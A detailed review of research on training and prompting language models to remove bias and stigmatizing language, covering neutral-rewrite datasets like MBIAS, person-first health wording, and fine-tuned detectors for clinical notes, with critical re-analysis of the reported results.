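To reduce the burden, Felkner and colleagues tried using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to extract the stereotypes from the survey answers. Only 38 per cent of its extractions were correct, and 31 per cent were not in the answers. Some reversed what respondents had said. For example, lesbians had reported that men catcalled them, and the model turned this into the stereotype that lesbians catcall others. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone from the community would still have to check its extractions against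 the answers.

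## Pairs of biased sentences and neutral rewrites

Unlike most of the datasets described so far, paired rewriting data include text that the model should not learn to write. Each input is a biased or toxic sentence, and the target is a respectful sentence that is supposed to mean the same thing. In an invented example, the input is "Old people are hopeless with computers, so put them on the phones" and the target is "Staff who are less comfortable with computers can take the phones."

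The training is ordinary SFT. Each prompt contains an instruction to remove bias, followed by a biased sentence, and the answer is the neutral rewrite. Including the prompt's tokens in the loss would also train the model to produce the biased sentences.

Shaina Raza and her colleagues at the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, fine-tuned two models on pairs of biased sentences and neutral rewrites. They report large reductions in bias, but much of the improvement was possible without fine-tuning.

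### Who wrote the rewrites

For *MBIAS*, Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024) took 8,500 English texts from their collection of about 3.7 million news and social media records. GPT-4 drafted a neutral version of each text, then twelve volunteers, a mix of experts and students, corrected the drafts and settled disagreements by majority vote. They were instructed to look for assumptions that everyone in a group thinks or behaves alike, mark the words responsible, and keep the original intent in the revision. One published pair replaces a claim that younger workers learn new technology faster than older ones with a statement that all employees have valuable skills.

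*Developing Safe and Responsible Large Language Model* (Raza, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal *Machine Learning* as Raza et al., 2025) presents the second model. Its dataset has 20,000 records from the same collection. Over about three months, five experts, each mentoring three students, labelled the texts for bias, toxicity, negative sentiment and harm, and wrote the safe versions.

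The researchers measured the annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If annotators agree 85 per cent of the time and would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. The reported values are 0.75 for toxicity, 0.70 for negative sentiment, 0.68 for harm and 0.62 for bias, although the paper gives 0.78 for bias elsewhere. The value for the rewrites is also 0.78, which is hard to interpret because kappa needs fixed categories. The annotators presumably agreed on whether a rewrite was acceptable, not on its wording.

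Both models used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in four bits each.

| | MBIAS | Safe and Responsible model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Four instruction-tuned Llama models, 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| Data | 8,500 pairs | 20,000 records, 13,999 of them for training |
| LoRA rank | 64 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 |
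| Training time on one GPU | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

More training did not help the second model. After five passes, it put Spanish phrases into the rewrite of an English sentence.

### The reported reductions

Raza and colleagues report that MBIAS reduced bias and toxicity by over 30 per cent on their own test set and by more than 90 per cent across demographic groups on an outside one. GPT-4 judged whether each text was biased or toxic, whether the rewrite had lost information, and whether its claims were faithful to the original. The baselines were Llama 2 and Mistral without fine-tuning, each with two example pairs in the prompt, and the same models with further prompt adjustments. These are the main results on the first test set, in per cent:

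| Text | Biased | Toxic | Knowledge retained | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 32.2 | 40.1 | – | – |
| Reviewed rewrites (the training target) | 17.4 | 14.5 | 82.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2, two examples | 18.7 | 21.8 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| Mistral, two examples | 6.6 | 4.5 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
| Mistral, adjusted prompt | 11.4 | 8.0 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| MBIAS | 9.5 | 8.7 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

Bias fell by 23 percentage points, or 71 per cent, and toxicity by 31 points, or 78 per cent. The figure of "over 30 per cent" therefore matches only the fall in toxicity measured in points. However, Mistral with two examples in its prompt removed more bias and toxicity than MBIAS, the fine-tuned version of the same model. But fine-tuning improved the retention of information by six points and faithfulness by three.

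The outside test used 430 items from ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. After editing, bias scores were on average 82 per cent lower. The fall exceeded 90 per cent for only two groups, people with mental disabilities (from 90.5 to 1.5) and people with physical disabilities (from 82.8 to 7.4). It was 70 per cent for women and 67 per cent for Chinese people. The average fall exceeds 90 per cent only if the toxicity scores after editing are compared with the bias scores before it.

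The starting scores are doubtful. All 13 also appear, identical to two decimal places, in the Safe and Responsible paper, where they are toxicity scores from a classifier called ToxiGen-RoBERTa. If that classifier produced them, the MBIAS percentages compare scores from one tool before editing with scores from a different tool afterward.

The Safe and Responsible experiments allow a clearer comparison because they include four generations of Llama. The table gives the percentage of outputs that Perspective rated toxic, first with two examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning. The original texts scored between 58 and 69 per cent. BOLD is a set of texts based on Wikipedia.

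| Base model | Own test set | ToxiGen | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 13.05 → 6.01 | 14.88 → 4.40 | 17.04 → 7.36 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.92 → 5.90 | 8.95 → 4.00 | 7.20 → 7.10 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 5.75 → 5.75 | 8.10 → 3.90 | 6.90 → 6.95 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 5.60 → 5.50 | 7.85 → 3.75 | 6.50 → 6.80 |

Fine-tuning helped Llama 2 a great deal, but on two of the three test sets, fine-tuning the newer models worked only about as well as giving them a prompt with two examples.

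Raza and colleagues also report that fine-tuning lowered the unsafe score from 13.05 to 5.92 per cent and raised retained knowledge from 72 to 90 per cent. They name Llama 3.2 as the base model, but the 13.05 matches their Perspective score for Llama 2, and the 5.92 matches their Llama 2 score from OpenAI's moderation tool. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that newer models benefit from fine-tuning.

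On ToxiGen-RoBERTa, prompted Llama 3.2 had an average toxicity score of 2.8 per cent across the 13 groups, and the fine-tuned version had 1.6 per cent. The 42 per cent reduction may look large because the starting score was small, but the absolute reduction was a modest 1.2 percentage points. Prompted GPT-4 averaged 1.2 per cent.

### Models as judges

GPT-4 drafted the MBIAS training targets and then scored the results, so a model that learned GPT-4's phrasing may have had an advantage. Yet GPT-4 also judged 17 per cent of the reviewed rewrites to be biased. Either the reviewers left a lot of bias in the training data or GPT-4 flags harmless text, and either problem would make the scores less reliable. Perspective tends to flag harmless mentions of identity groups, so an editor can improve its score by not mentioning the group at all.

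In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) had professional news editors grade rewrites of 50 biased news sentences for remaining bias, lost facts, changed meaning, grammar and style. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 then graded the same rewrites. Their agreement with the editors was close to chance, with two-rater kappas from −0.05 to 0.20. The models tended to give top marks for preserving facts where the editors gave low ones.

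Those judges are old, but *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) found a similar problem with newer models when it tested political headlines. In the first experiment, 179 Republicans read headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC, some with emotive words replaced by milder ones. The milder wording had no effect on how much readers trusted the headlines, but six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, predicted a clear effect when they simulated the same readers. In a second experiment, a deeper change to how the headlines framed the issue did increase conservatives' trust. Political slant is not demographic bias, but the result is a reason not to substitute a model's reaction to softer wording for a person's.

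Human evaluators can give high ratings to rewrites that change the meaning. In *MBIAS*, three evaluators rated 200 outputs from 1 to 5. In one output, the model replaced a claim that women are bad at science with a statement that women may face challenges in science and have contributed a great deal to it. The evaluators gave this output 4.9 for retaining the content, although the two sentences have different meanings.

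*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026), from the same Toronto group, reports more modest figures for a newer toolkit that marks each biased phrase, explains the problem and suggests a replacement. On news sentences from outside the training data, its two fine-tuned Qwen models removed 58 and 61 per cent of the bias, according to GPT-4o-mini. They also invented content at rates of 5.3 and 3.6 per cent. The paper has no untrained baseline, so the benefit of the fine-tuning is again unclear.

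### What a rewrite can delete

A sentence that only expresses a stereotype has no neutral version with the same meaning, so the MBIAS annotators often wrote the opposite. They changed a claim that people with mental health problems are unreliable workers to a statement that such conditions do not determine reliability. In another pair, they replaced a checkable claim, that migrants send most of their earnings home, with a vague compliment on a different subject, that migrants contribute to economic diversity.

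A neutral rewrite can change the meaning of a sentence. That may be acceptable when the purpose is to stop a model from insulting people, but it is much worse when the text reports how someone else behaved. For example, a model trained to remove stereotypes could turn the invented complaint "My manager says Black women are too aggressive to lead a team" into "My manager and I have different views on leadership", which deletes the report of discrimination along with the offensive words.

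*Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes sample pairs in a prompt. In one pair, the original sentence accuses the Catholic Church of being more welcoming to an unrepentant rapist than to a married gay man. The rewrite says only that the church is full of unrighteous people. It still insults the church but removes the accusation about its treatment of gay people.

Neutral rewrites of job advertisements can also lose information, though less obviously. As a case study, Raza and colleagues adapted their model to 500 public job postings, and the average number of biased terms per posting fell from 3.5 to 1.4. In their example, an advertisement for a young, energetic developer who can work long hours becomes one for a committed developer who can thrive in a fast-paced environment. Removing "young" is sensible, but applicants need to know about the long hours. If the employer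 still prefers young people, the new wording only hides that preference.

The kind of pairs used in training affects how much a model changes. Schlicht and colleagues included a small model, T5, which they had fine-tuned on sentences that Wikipedia editors had made more neutral, usually with light edits. The editors' verdicts, as percentages of the 50 rewrites, were:

| Model | Fully unbiased | All facts kept | Meaning kept |
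|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on Wikipedia edits | 34 | 78 | 82 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 86 | 16 | 26 |
| ChatGPT | 84 | 38 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 24 | 26 |

The chat models removed more bias but rewrote far more than they needed to. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) found the same tendency on Wikipedia text, where models removed 79 per cent of the words that editors had removed but also made many other changes. Crowdworkers still tended to rate the models' versions as more neutral and more fluent, so readers' approval is a poor check on whether a rewrite preserves the original content.

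Newer methods try to penalize lost meaning during training. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses DPO, and its rejected answers include rewrites that remove the bias but distort the sentence. Yu and colleagues start from ParaDetox, a set of about 11,000 pairs of toxic and polite sentences. (*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, from 2024, extends such data to nine languages.) They take a fifth of the training pairs, drop those whose two sentences differ too much, and fine-tune a model on the rest. Reinforcement learning then rewards rewrites that are both non-toxic and similar to the original. Their test score for each rewrite is

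J = non-toxic (0 or 1) × similarity (0 to 1) × fluent (0 or 1)

so a rewrite that remains toxic gets zero however faithful it is. With Llama 3.1, average J was 65.4 per cent after SFT on the full data and 69.6 after the two-stage training. The human rewrites scored 65.4. This does not show that the model edits better than people, since its training rewarded much the same qualities that the test measures.

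Both versions also did worse on unfamiliar text. On one outside dataset, the share of non-toxic rewrites fell from 86 to 64 per cent for the SFT model and from 96 to 71 per cent for the other version. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weak on implicit toxicity, which is a serious gap for reducing bias because many stereotypes are expressed politely.

### Does the model's own writing change?

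A model trained on these pairs learns to edit given text on request, like the Polish models trained on inclusive rewrites, but its own open-ended answers may not change. The main reported reductions do not show whether they do, because the tests had models rewrite statements from ToxiGen and BOLD instead of answering open questions.

The closest evidence comes from testing the Safe and Responsible model on StereoSet, which measures the probabilities the model itself assigns to text. Compared with prompted Llama 3.2, the stereotype score improved from 59.2 to 54.5 for gender and from 66.8 to 52.8 for race. It barely changed for religion (62.9 to 62.2) and got worse for profession (56.2 to 62.1). Raza and colleagues still report a better combined score (icat) for profession, but the standard formula gives a fall from 79.1 to 69.7. They left testing of general knowledge to future work.

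Training on the rewrites alone, as running text, acts on the model's own writing more directly. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a Qwen model rewrite a collection of hate speech. To steer it, they trained a second, smaller model on the original hate speech and lowered the scores of the tokens that this model favoured most. They generated several rewrites of each text and kept the one with the highest value of

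0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

The researchers then fine-tuned other models on the rewritten text and had them continue each ToxiGen statement 25 times. For Llama 2, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 59 to 16 per cent. It fell almost as much for statements about disability, a subject the researchers had left out of the rewritten text.

The training also made the model considerably worse in other ways. Perplexity, measured by the original Llama 2, rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the variety of word pairs in the continuations fell by half. Accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped from 40.9 to 38.6 per cent. Some of the lower toxicity may reflect duller, more repetitive text. One classifier, Detoxify, both chose the training texts and scored the final models, and it measures toxicity, not whether a model treats groups alike. A more direct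 test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on the pairs and another on the rewrites alone, then ask both for stories, advice and job references without mentioning bias.

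## Person-first and non-stigmatizing language in health answers

Health language is a narrower target than bias in general because professional bodies have already published lists of words to avoid and their replacements. Changing a noun is also less risky than rewriting an opinion, since "Addicts need treatment" and "People with addiction need treatment" make the same claim. The task looks well suited to SFT on a curated dataset, but nearly all the published work relies on prompts. No completed study appears to have fine-tuned a model to write person-first health answers and reported how well it worked.

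### What the guidelines recommend

Person-first language names the person before the condition, and most guidelines combine it with advice on which clinical terms to use. These recommendations on alcohol and drugs come from Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, a Boston hospital group's account of its own research:

| Term to avoid | Objection | Alternative |
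|---|---|---|
| Addict | Judgemental label | Person with substance use disorder |
| Junkie | Derogatory | Person actively using substances |
| Alcoholism | Outdated, not clinical | Alcohol use disorder |
| Habit | Trivializes a medical disorder | Alcohol use disorder, unhealthy use |
| Clean or dirty | Implies moral purity | Testing negative or positive |
| Addicted baby | Labels and blames the infant | Newborn with neonatal withdrawal syndrome |

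Some of these changes put the person first, while the others replace a moral or dated term with a medical one. For obesity and mental illness, the usual advice is to write "people with obesity" instead of "the obese" and "a person with schizophrenia" instead of "a schizophrenic".

A text can also stigmatize someone without using any listed word. For example, "She claims to be in pain" suggests that she may be lying. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a prompt for rewriting medical notes covers three broader faults: blaming patients for their condition, casting doubt on what they report, and disparaging their character.

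Person-first wording is the wrong default for some groups. Many Deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own language and culture, and prefer "Deaf person" to "person with a hearing impairment". *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites research in which 87 per cent of autistic adults in the United States preferred identity-first terms such as "autistic person".

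Schumann and Zohny (2025), in *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, describe another study in which participants with an autism diagnosis liked "autistic", "autistic person" and "person on the autism spectrum" about equally, and better than "person with autism" or "person with autism spectrum disorder". "Person on the autism spectrum" also puts the person first, so participants probably disliked the suggestion of an ailment more than the word order.

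The American Hospital Association (2024) promotes person-first language but accepts that one person may prefer "alcoholic" and another "person with alcohol use disorder". It advises staff to use whichever term the person says they prefer.

### Does the wording change attitudes?

In the experiments that Schumann and Zohny review, participants typically read about the same group under different names and then rated it. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Willingness to help and sympathy were higher for "people with addiction" than for "addicts" (d = 0.61, a moderate to large effect). Automatic negative associations were weaker for "person with substance use disorder" than for "substance abuser" (d = 0.39). The second comparison also replaces "abuse" with "disorder", so the difference could come from the word order,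 the less accusing word, or both.

Other results were weaker or null. Person-first wording slightly lowered the perceived risk that violent offenders would reoffend (d = 0.21) but made no difference for people convicted of nonviolent property or drug offences. In a study of twelve pairs of terms, it improved impressions only when it replaced "leper" or "psychotic".

Schumann and Zohny tried to explain this variation in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect the data. They expected person-first language to change attitudes toward violent criminals less than attitudes toward physically disabled people, because attitudes that matter a great deal to people are harder to change. They recruited 681 adults in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 522. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, with an asterisk where ratings differed significantly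 between the two wordings (p < 0.05).

| Rating | "The physically disabled" → "people with a physical disability" | "Violent criminals" → "people who have committed a violent crime" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive stereotypes | 3.79 → 3.49* | 2.63 → 2.58 |
| Negative stereotypes | 1.65 → 1.85 | 3.88 → 3.49* |
| Dehumanization | 2.21 → 2.38* | 3.50 → 3.40 |
| Negative feelings | 1.19 → 1.18 | 4.25 → 3.86* |
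| Unwillingness to associate | 1.71 → 1.79 | 4.50 → 4.08* |

The results were nearly the opposite of the prediction. Person-first wording improved three ratings of violent criminals by about half a standard deviation each. It did not significantly improve any rating of disabled people, and it made two slightly worse. One of these changes, a rise in dehumanization (p = 0.029), does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Schumann and Zohny used to plan their sample.

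The study could not test the role of attitude importance as planned, partly because participants did not view physical disability negatively. Exploratory analyses found no convincing evidence that attitude importance mattered.

The exclusions also complicate the comparison. The researchers removed 47 of the 136 people who read "people who have committed a violent crime" because they later recalled the phrase as "violent criminals". Nobody made the opposite mistake. The remaining groups may therefore differ in attentiveness, though a less strict analysis of 673 people gave largely the same results.

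Together, the experiments support changing the wording for addiction more clearly than for physical disability. But there is also a case for respectful wording based on how patients themselves react, rather than on bystanders' attitudes. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*, cite a study in which 10 per cent of 22,959 patients who had read their own clinical notes felt judged or offended by them.

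Few experiments have tested text written by models. Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, randomly assigned 2,141 people to read model-written answers to Reddit questions about opioid addiction, human answers to the same questions, or nothing. Attitudes to addiction medication improved by 0.25 points after the model's answers, 0.11 points with no reading and 0.01 points after the human answers. Attitudes to people with the condition did not differ significantly between those who read the model's answers and those who read nothing. Views of the condition itself worsened by 0.23 points after the model's answers, compared with 0.16 points with no reading.

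The model's answers were also more optimistic and supportive than the human ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about terminology. In their review, *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, de Vries and Schaub (2026) describe the experiment as a comparison of stigmatizing and destigmatizing text, but Mittal and colleagues did not make that comparison.

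### What models write by default

In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Addiction Medicine*, Yichen Wang and colleagues gave 14 models 60 prompts about alcohol use disorder, alcohol-related liver disease and substance use disorder. Physicians checked the answers against guidelines from two US health institutes. According to Mass General Brigham, 35.4 per cent of the answers contained stigmatizing language. When the researchers added instructions to the prompt, the figure fell to 6.3 per cent.

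Mass General Brigham describes this as an 88 per cent reduction in likelihood, but the rate fell by 82 per cent. The higher figure matches the fall in the odds, which are the number of stigmatizing answers divided by the number of others:

1 − (6.3/93.7) / (35.4/64.6) ≈ 0.88

Either way, a few lines of instructions removed most of the problem without any training.

Longer answers were more likely to contain stigmatizing language, partly because they have more opportunities to include at least one listed term. A fine-tuned model could improve its score just by writing less, so a fair comparison needs to use answers of similar length or measure the number of listed terms per thousand words.

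The models probably learned these terms from ordinary medical writing. *Stigmatizing Language for Alcohol Use Disorder and Liver Disease* examined the websites of 82 US liver transplant centres that discussed alcohol-related conditions. Terms such as "alcoholic" and "alcohol abuse" appeared on 87.8 per cent of those sites.

De Vries and Schaub report that models use labels such as "addict" especially when the question contains them, and that they use person-first terms more reliably for depression and anxiety than for addiction.

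Chatbots default to medical language when discussing autism. *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in the United States, England and Türkiye. Between 57 and 71 per cent of their answers used mainly medical language, and at most 2 per cent mainly described autism as a difference instead of a disorder. Applying the addiction guidelines to every condition would probably make this imbalance worse.

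Counts based on word lists can overstate how much stigmatizing language a text contains. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) found listed terms in 21 per cent of sections of AI-drafted medical notes (14,207 of 66,297). Clinicians editing the drafts removed 4,014 such terms, but more than half were "control", "believes" or "unsure". "Control" is harmless in "blood pressure control", and clinicians often delete words for reasons unrelated to stigma.

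Word lists also miss stigma expressed in acceptable words. For example, a model can say "person with schizophrenia" throughout a conversation and still advise a group not to invite him. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conversations involving 93 kinds of stigma, after removing any that five harmful-content detectors had flagged. The models expressed stigma more often in group chats than when advising one person. When one speaker stigmatized somebody and three others agreed, an average of 97.5 per cent of the models' replies expressed stigma, according to a classifier trained on human judgements.

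### Prompting models to rewrite Reddit posts

The most detailed experiment on changing language about addiction, *Words Matter* (Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2024), used prompting rather than fine-tuning. It had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B rewrite stigmatizing Reddit posts. Drexel University's *AI Can Help Us Choose Words More Carefully When Talking About Addiction* also describes the system as "prompt-engineered".

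Bouzoubaa and colleagues collected 3.8 million posts from two general forums and two forums for health professionals. They avoided drug forums because members there often describe stigma they have experienced or directed at themselves. After they removed deleted and very short posts, 1.51 million remained (the paper's summary gives 1.2 million). GPT-3.5 labeled 33,064 of these as drug-related, and GPT-4 confirmed 16,277 of those labels.

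GPT-4 then found stigmatizing language in 3,207 posts. The stigma was directed at other people in 1,949 posts, was directed at the writer in 1,199, and concerned institutions in 59. The final dataset contains rewrites of 1,649 posts, all of which originally had stigma directed at other people. Elsewhere the paper gives 1,649 as the total number of such posts, and it does not explain why this is 300 fewer than the 1,949 first reported.

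The researchers based their prompts on four elements of stigma that the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan identified. Labelling reduces people to a name such as "junkie", and stereotyping assumes they all have the same faults. Separation treats them as a different kind of person from "us", and discrimination means treating them worse or calling for others to do so.

They compared three set-ups with each model. The baseline prompt contained only a request for a de-stigmatized version. The informed prompt defined the four elements, gave examples and explained the harm. The third set-up added a description of the post's emotion, punctuation and style, which the model had to preserve. Five reviewers compared the six versions of each of 110 posts, and the table shows how often each version came first.

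| Set-up | Model | Best overall | Least stigmatizing | Most faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, with style | GPT-4 | 37 | 18 | 49 |
| Informed | GPT-4 | 24 | 7 | 33 |
| Informed | Llama 3 | 19 | 8 | 16 |
| Informed, with style | Llama 3 | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| Baseline | Llama 3 | 9 | 32 | 2 |
| Baseline | GPT-4 | 6 | 40 | 2 |

The baseline prompts removed the most stigma but preserved the least of the original post. In one case, the writer had attacked drug decriminalization and complained about "druggies" and "junkies". GPT-4 removed the writer's opinion along with the insults, turning the post into a statement that decriminalization is "a complex and controversial topic that merits a thoughtful discussion".

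Even the preferred set-up changed meanings. In an example the paper presents as a success, "I have no empathy for drug addicts" becomes "I find it difficult to empathize with individuals facing substance use challenges," and the writer's remark that people who start usually end up dead becomes a vague reference to heartbreaking outcomes. This may be acceptable in a forum tool because, as Drexel University points out, the user can reject the suggestion. In a health answer, it would be a serious error to replace a risk of death with a mention of heartbreak.

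The 1,649 pairs could serve as fine-tuning data, but they would be a poor match for health advice because they would train a model to edit angry posts rather than answer questions. People also compared the versions of only 110 posts.

### The missing fine-tuning experiment

Researchers have fine-tuned models to detect stigmatizing language in hospital notes, as in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026). Published work on HIV also focuses on detection, as in *Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models* (2026). But a model that recognizes a stigmatizing term does not necessarily avoid it in its own answers.

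The closest plan for training a model to use non-stigmatizing language in health answers is ENGAGE, a project that Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It will test ways to edit sentences in home nursing notes rather than answers to patients' questions. Five reviewers will rewrite stigmatizing sentences and settle disagreements over several rounds. The training set will draw on 2,500 notes, 500 for each of five kinds of stigma, and the test set will have 4,000 sentences. The researchers will compare simple synonym lists, a method that deletes and replaces the stigmatizing phrase, and trained language models. A separate panel, including nurses and a patient, will rate whether each rewrite removes the stigma and preserves the meaning. The researchers expect to finish by April 2027.

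*MindGuard* (2024) presents a fine-tuned model for "stigma-free" mental health first aid, but its training examples about stigma are meant to improve how the model measures its own uncertainty. *SSR* (2026) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to imitate patients who stigmatize themselves, rather than to avoid stigmatizing language. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) proposes fine-tuning on corrected reasoning about mental illness but leaves it to future work.

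The gap may exist partly because prompting works well enough. It costs almost nothing, and a clinic can change a prompt the same day that its guidelines change. A training run would have to reduce the remaining 6.3 per cent, and researchers would need about 700 answers from each version of the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 3.15 per cent.

Training would still have the advantage of working for people who use the model directly and have never heard of person-first language. It might also help where the right wording depends on judgement, which is difficult to convey in a short prompt. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) found that neither adding examples to the prompt nor assigning the model a persona brought its judgements of anti-autistic language into line with those of human annotators. Whether fine-tuning would do better is unknown.

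### Turning a style rule into training data

Suppose a developer wants a model to follow this invented rule: "When you describe people in your own words, write 'person with alcohol use disorder', not 'alcoholic'." The developer collects several hundred questions about alcohol. Half contain "alcoholic", so that the model learns not to copy the user's term. Before fine-tuning, the model answers every question, and an editor changes only the words that break the rule.

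Light editing focuses training on the changed wording. If an editor changes five tokens in a 200-token answer, and the model gives each changed token a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.9, the changed tokens contribute 19.6 to the loss (5 × 3.91) and the other 195 contribute 20.5 (195 × 0.105). The edits account for almost half the total. If a professional writer had composed the whole answer and the model gave the other tokens an average probability of about 0.3, those five tokens would account for only 8 per cent, and most of the loss would come from the writer's style.

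A search-and-replace program could not do the editing reliably. If the model's draft warns that alcoholics should be careful with paracetamol, the program would substitute "people with alcohol use disorder". But the danger comes from heavy drinking, and some people drink heavily without having the disorder, while others with the diagnosis have not drunk for years. "People who drink heavily" is more accurate and avoids a label.

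The dataset also needs cases in which the rule should not apply, or should apply only in part:

| Situation | What the user asks for | Wording in the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Advice about a brother who is "an alcoholic" | "Your brother" and "alcohol use disorder", with no lecture about the user's word |
| Stated preference | A short biography of the user, who wants to be called "a recovering alcoholic" | "A recovering alcoholic" |
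| Quotation | A complaint about a nurse who called the user "a junkie" | "Junkie", in quotation marks |
| Search terms | A database search for studies of drinking and liver disease | "Alcoholic", "alcoholism" and "alcohol abuse" as well as the newer terms |
| Proper name | Information about Alcoholics Anonymous | The organization's real name |
| Another group's usage | A leaflet for autistic adults | "Autistic adults", unless the user asks for something else |

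Each exception has a practical purpose. Removing "junkie" from the complaint would delete the evidence, just as some neutral rewrites of biased sentences delete reports of discrimination. A literature search without the older terms would miss older studies that use them. Proper names can also cause scoring errors, because some, such as the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, contain discouraged terms.

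A few exceptions among hundreds of ordinary examples may not be enough to teach a model when to keep a word like "alcoholic", because a model that always replaced it would still have a low loss. Adding nearly identical examples should help. In one, the user calls her brother an alcoholic. In another, she adds that he uses the word himself and wants it in the speech she is writing for him. The correct wording differs only because of his preference, so the model has to learn to use that preference when choosing the word.

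People with the condition should help write and check the examples. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) describe a usable procedure in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. They recruited 110 disabled people, trained them with examples of strong and weak annotations, and gave each a short story about someone with a similar disability. For every sentence that might be ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), participants copied the offending words, explained the problem in under 300 characters and wrote a corrected sentence.

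Smith and colleagues paid people $4.50 for a survey planned to take 15 minutes, plus a bonus if they needed longer. At that rate, having three people review each of 1,000 answers would cost $13,500 if each answer took as long as a story.

The reviewers will sometimes disagree. One of the stories describes a blind woman who feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her coffee fills the room. In a follow-up study, 33 per cent of participants considered the line ableist because it treats making coffee as an achievement. A developer could drop such cases or keep several acceptable versions, but a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

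A clinician has to check the examples too, because kinder wording can introduce medical errors. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, prompted GPT-3.5 to rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in empathetic, plain language. The model changed "No suicidality" to "does not express any suicidal thoughts", which leaves out suicidal intentions and behaviour. In another note, it wrote that a patient felt she didn't sleep, when the original said she felt she slept adequately. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but an error in a training example could affect many later answers.

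The developer should score the finished model separately on ordinary questions and exceptions. A model that never writes "alcoholic" would score perfectly on the ordinary questions but fail exceptions such as the request for search terms, just as a model can eliminate its measured bias on BBQ by always answering "unknown". The developer should also test medical accuracy, compare the trained model with the original model given a good prompt, and include questions about autism and deafness to check whether the model applies the alcohol rule to groups that prefer different wording.

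## Fine-tuning on clinical notes and patient cases

Clinical notes contain many of the terms that health guidelines discourage. Some researchers have fine-tuned models to find these terms. Others have fine-tuned a model on patient cases that differ only in sex or ethnicity, to make it answer equally well for everyone.

Detecting biased words, writing without them, and treating patients equally are separate abilities. A model could correctly flag "drug-seeking" in a note and still recommend weaker pain relief for that patient. Most of the medical evidence is about detection.

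Researchers train a detector with ordinary SFT, using a note as the prompt and a label such as "yes" or "no" as the answer. The data include plenty of stigmatizing text, but the model learns to produce only the label.

### A detector for intensive-care notes

In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3 8B to find stigmatizing language about addiction. The clinical notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized intensive-care records from a Boston hospital.

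A program searched 2,083,180 progress notes for terms on a list based on guidance from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse and found at least one term in 42,641 of them. The researchers then applied rules about quotation marks, who was speaking and the surrounding words. For example, a note that quoted a patient as feeling "stinking drunk" did not count as stigmatizing. One addiction specialist reviewed the notes that the rules could not classify.

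This process labelled 38,552 notes as stigmatizing and 4,089 as harmless. To balance the two classes, Sethi and colleagues added about 34,500 notes that contained none of the terms and labelled them all harmless, for a total of just over 77,000.

They compared five methods. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for stigmatizing and harmless notes.

| Method | What the model received | All test notes | Test notes with a listed term |
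|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | No model | 0.680 | 0.340 |
| Plain prompt | The note and the question | about 0.85 | – |
| Retrieval | Also the most relevant guideline entries | about 0.89 | – |
| Full guidelines | Also every guideline entry | 0.890 | 0.690 |
| SFT | The note and the question, after training | 0.970 | 0.896 |

The fine-tuned model labelled 97.2 per cent of the test notes correctly. Training used LoRA with a rank of 8 and took about six hours on eight graphics processors.

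### How keyword labels inflate accuracy

A model can score well on this test by learning the list of terms. Every stigmatizing note contains a listed term, and nearly 90 per cent of the harmless notes contain none. A program that flagged every note with a listed term would be right 94.7 per cent of the time by the study's overall counts, and 86.4 per cent by the test set's counts. The keyword search in the table did much worse, probably because it compared only single words with the list and so missed two-word terms such as "alcohol abuse".

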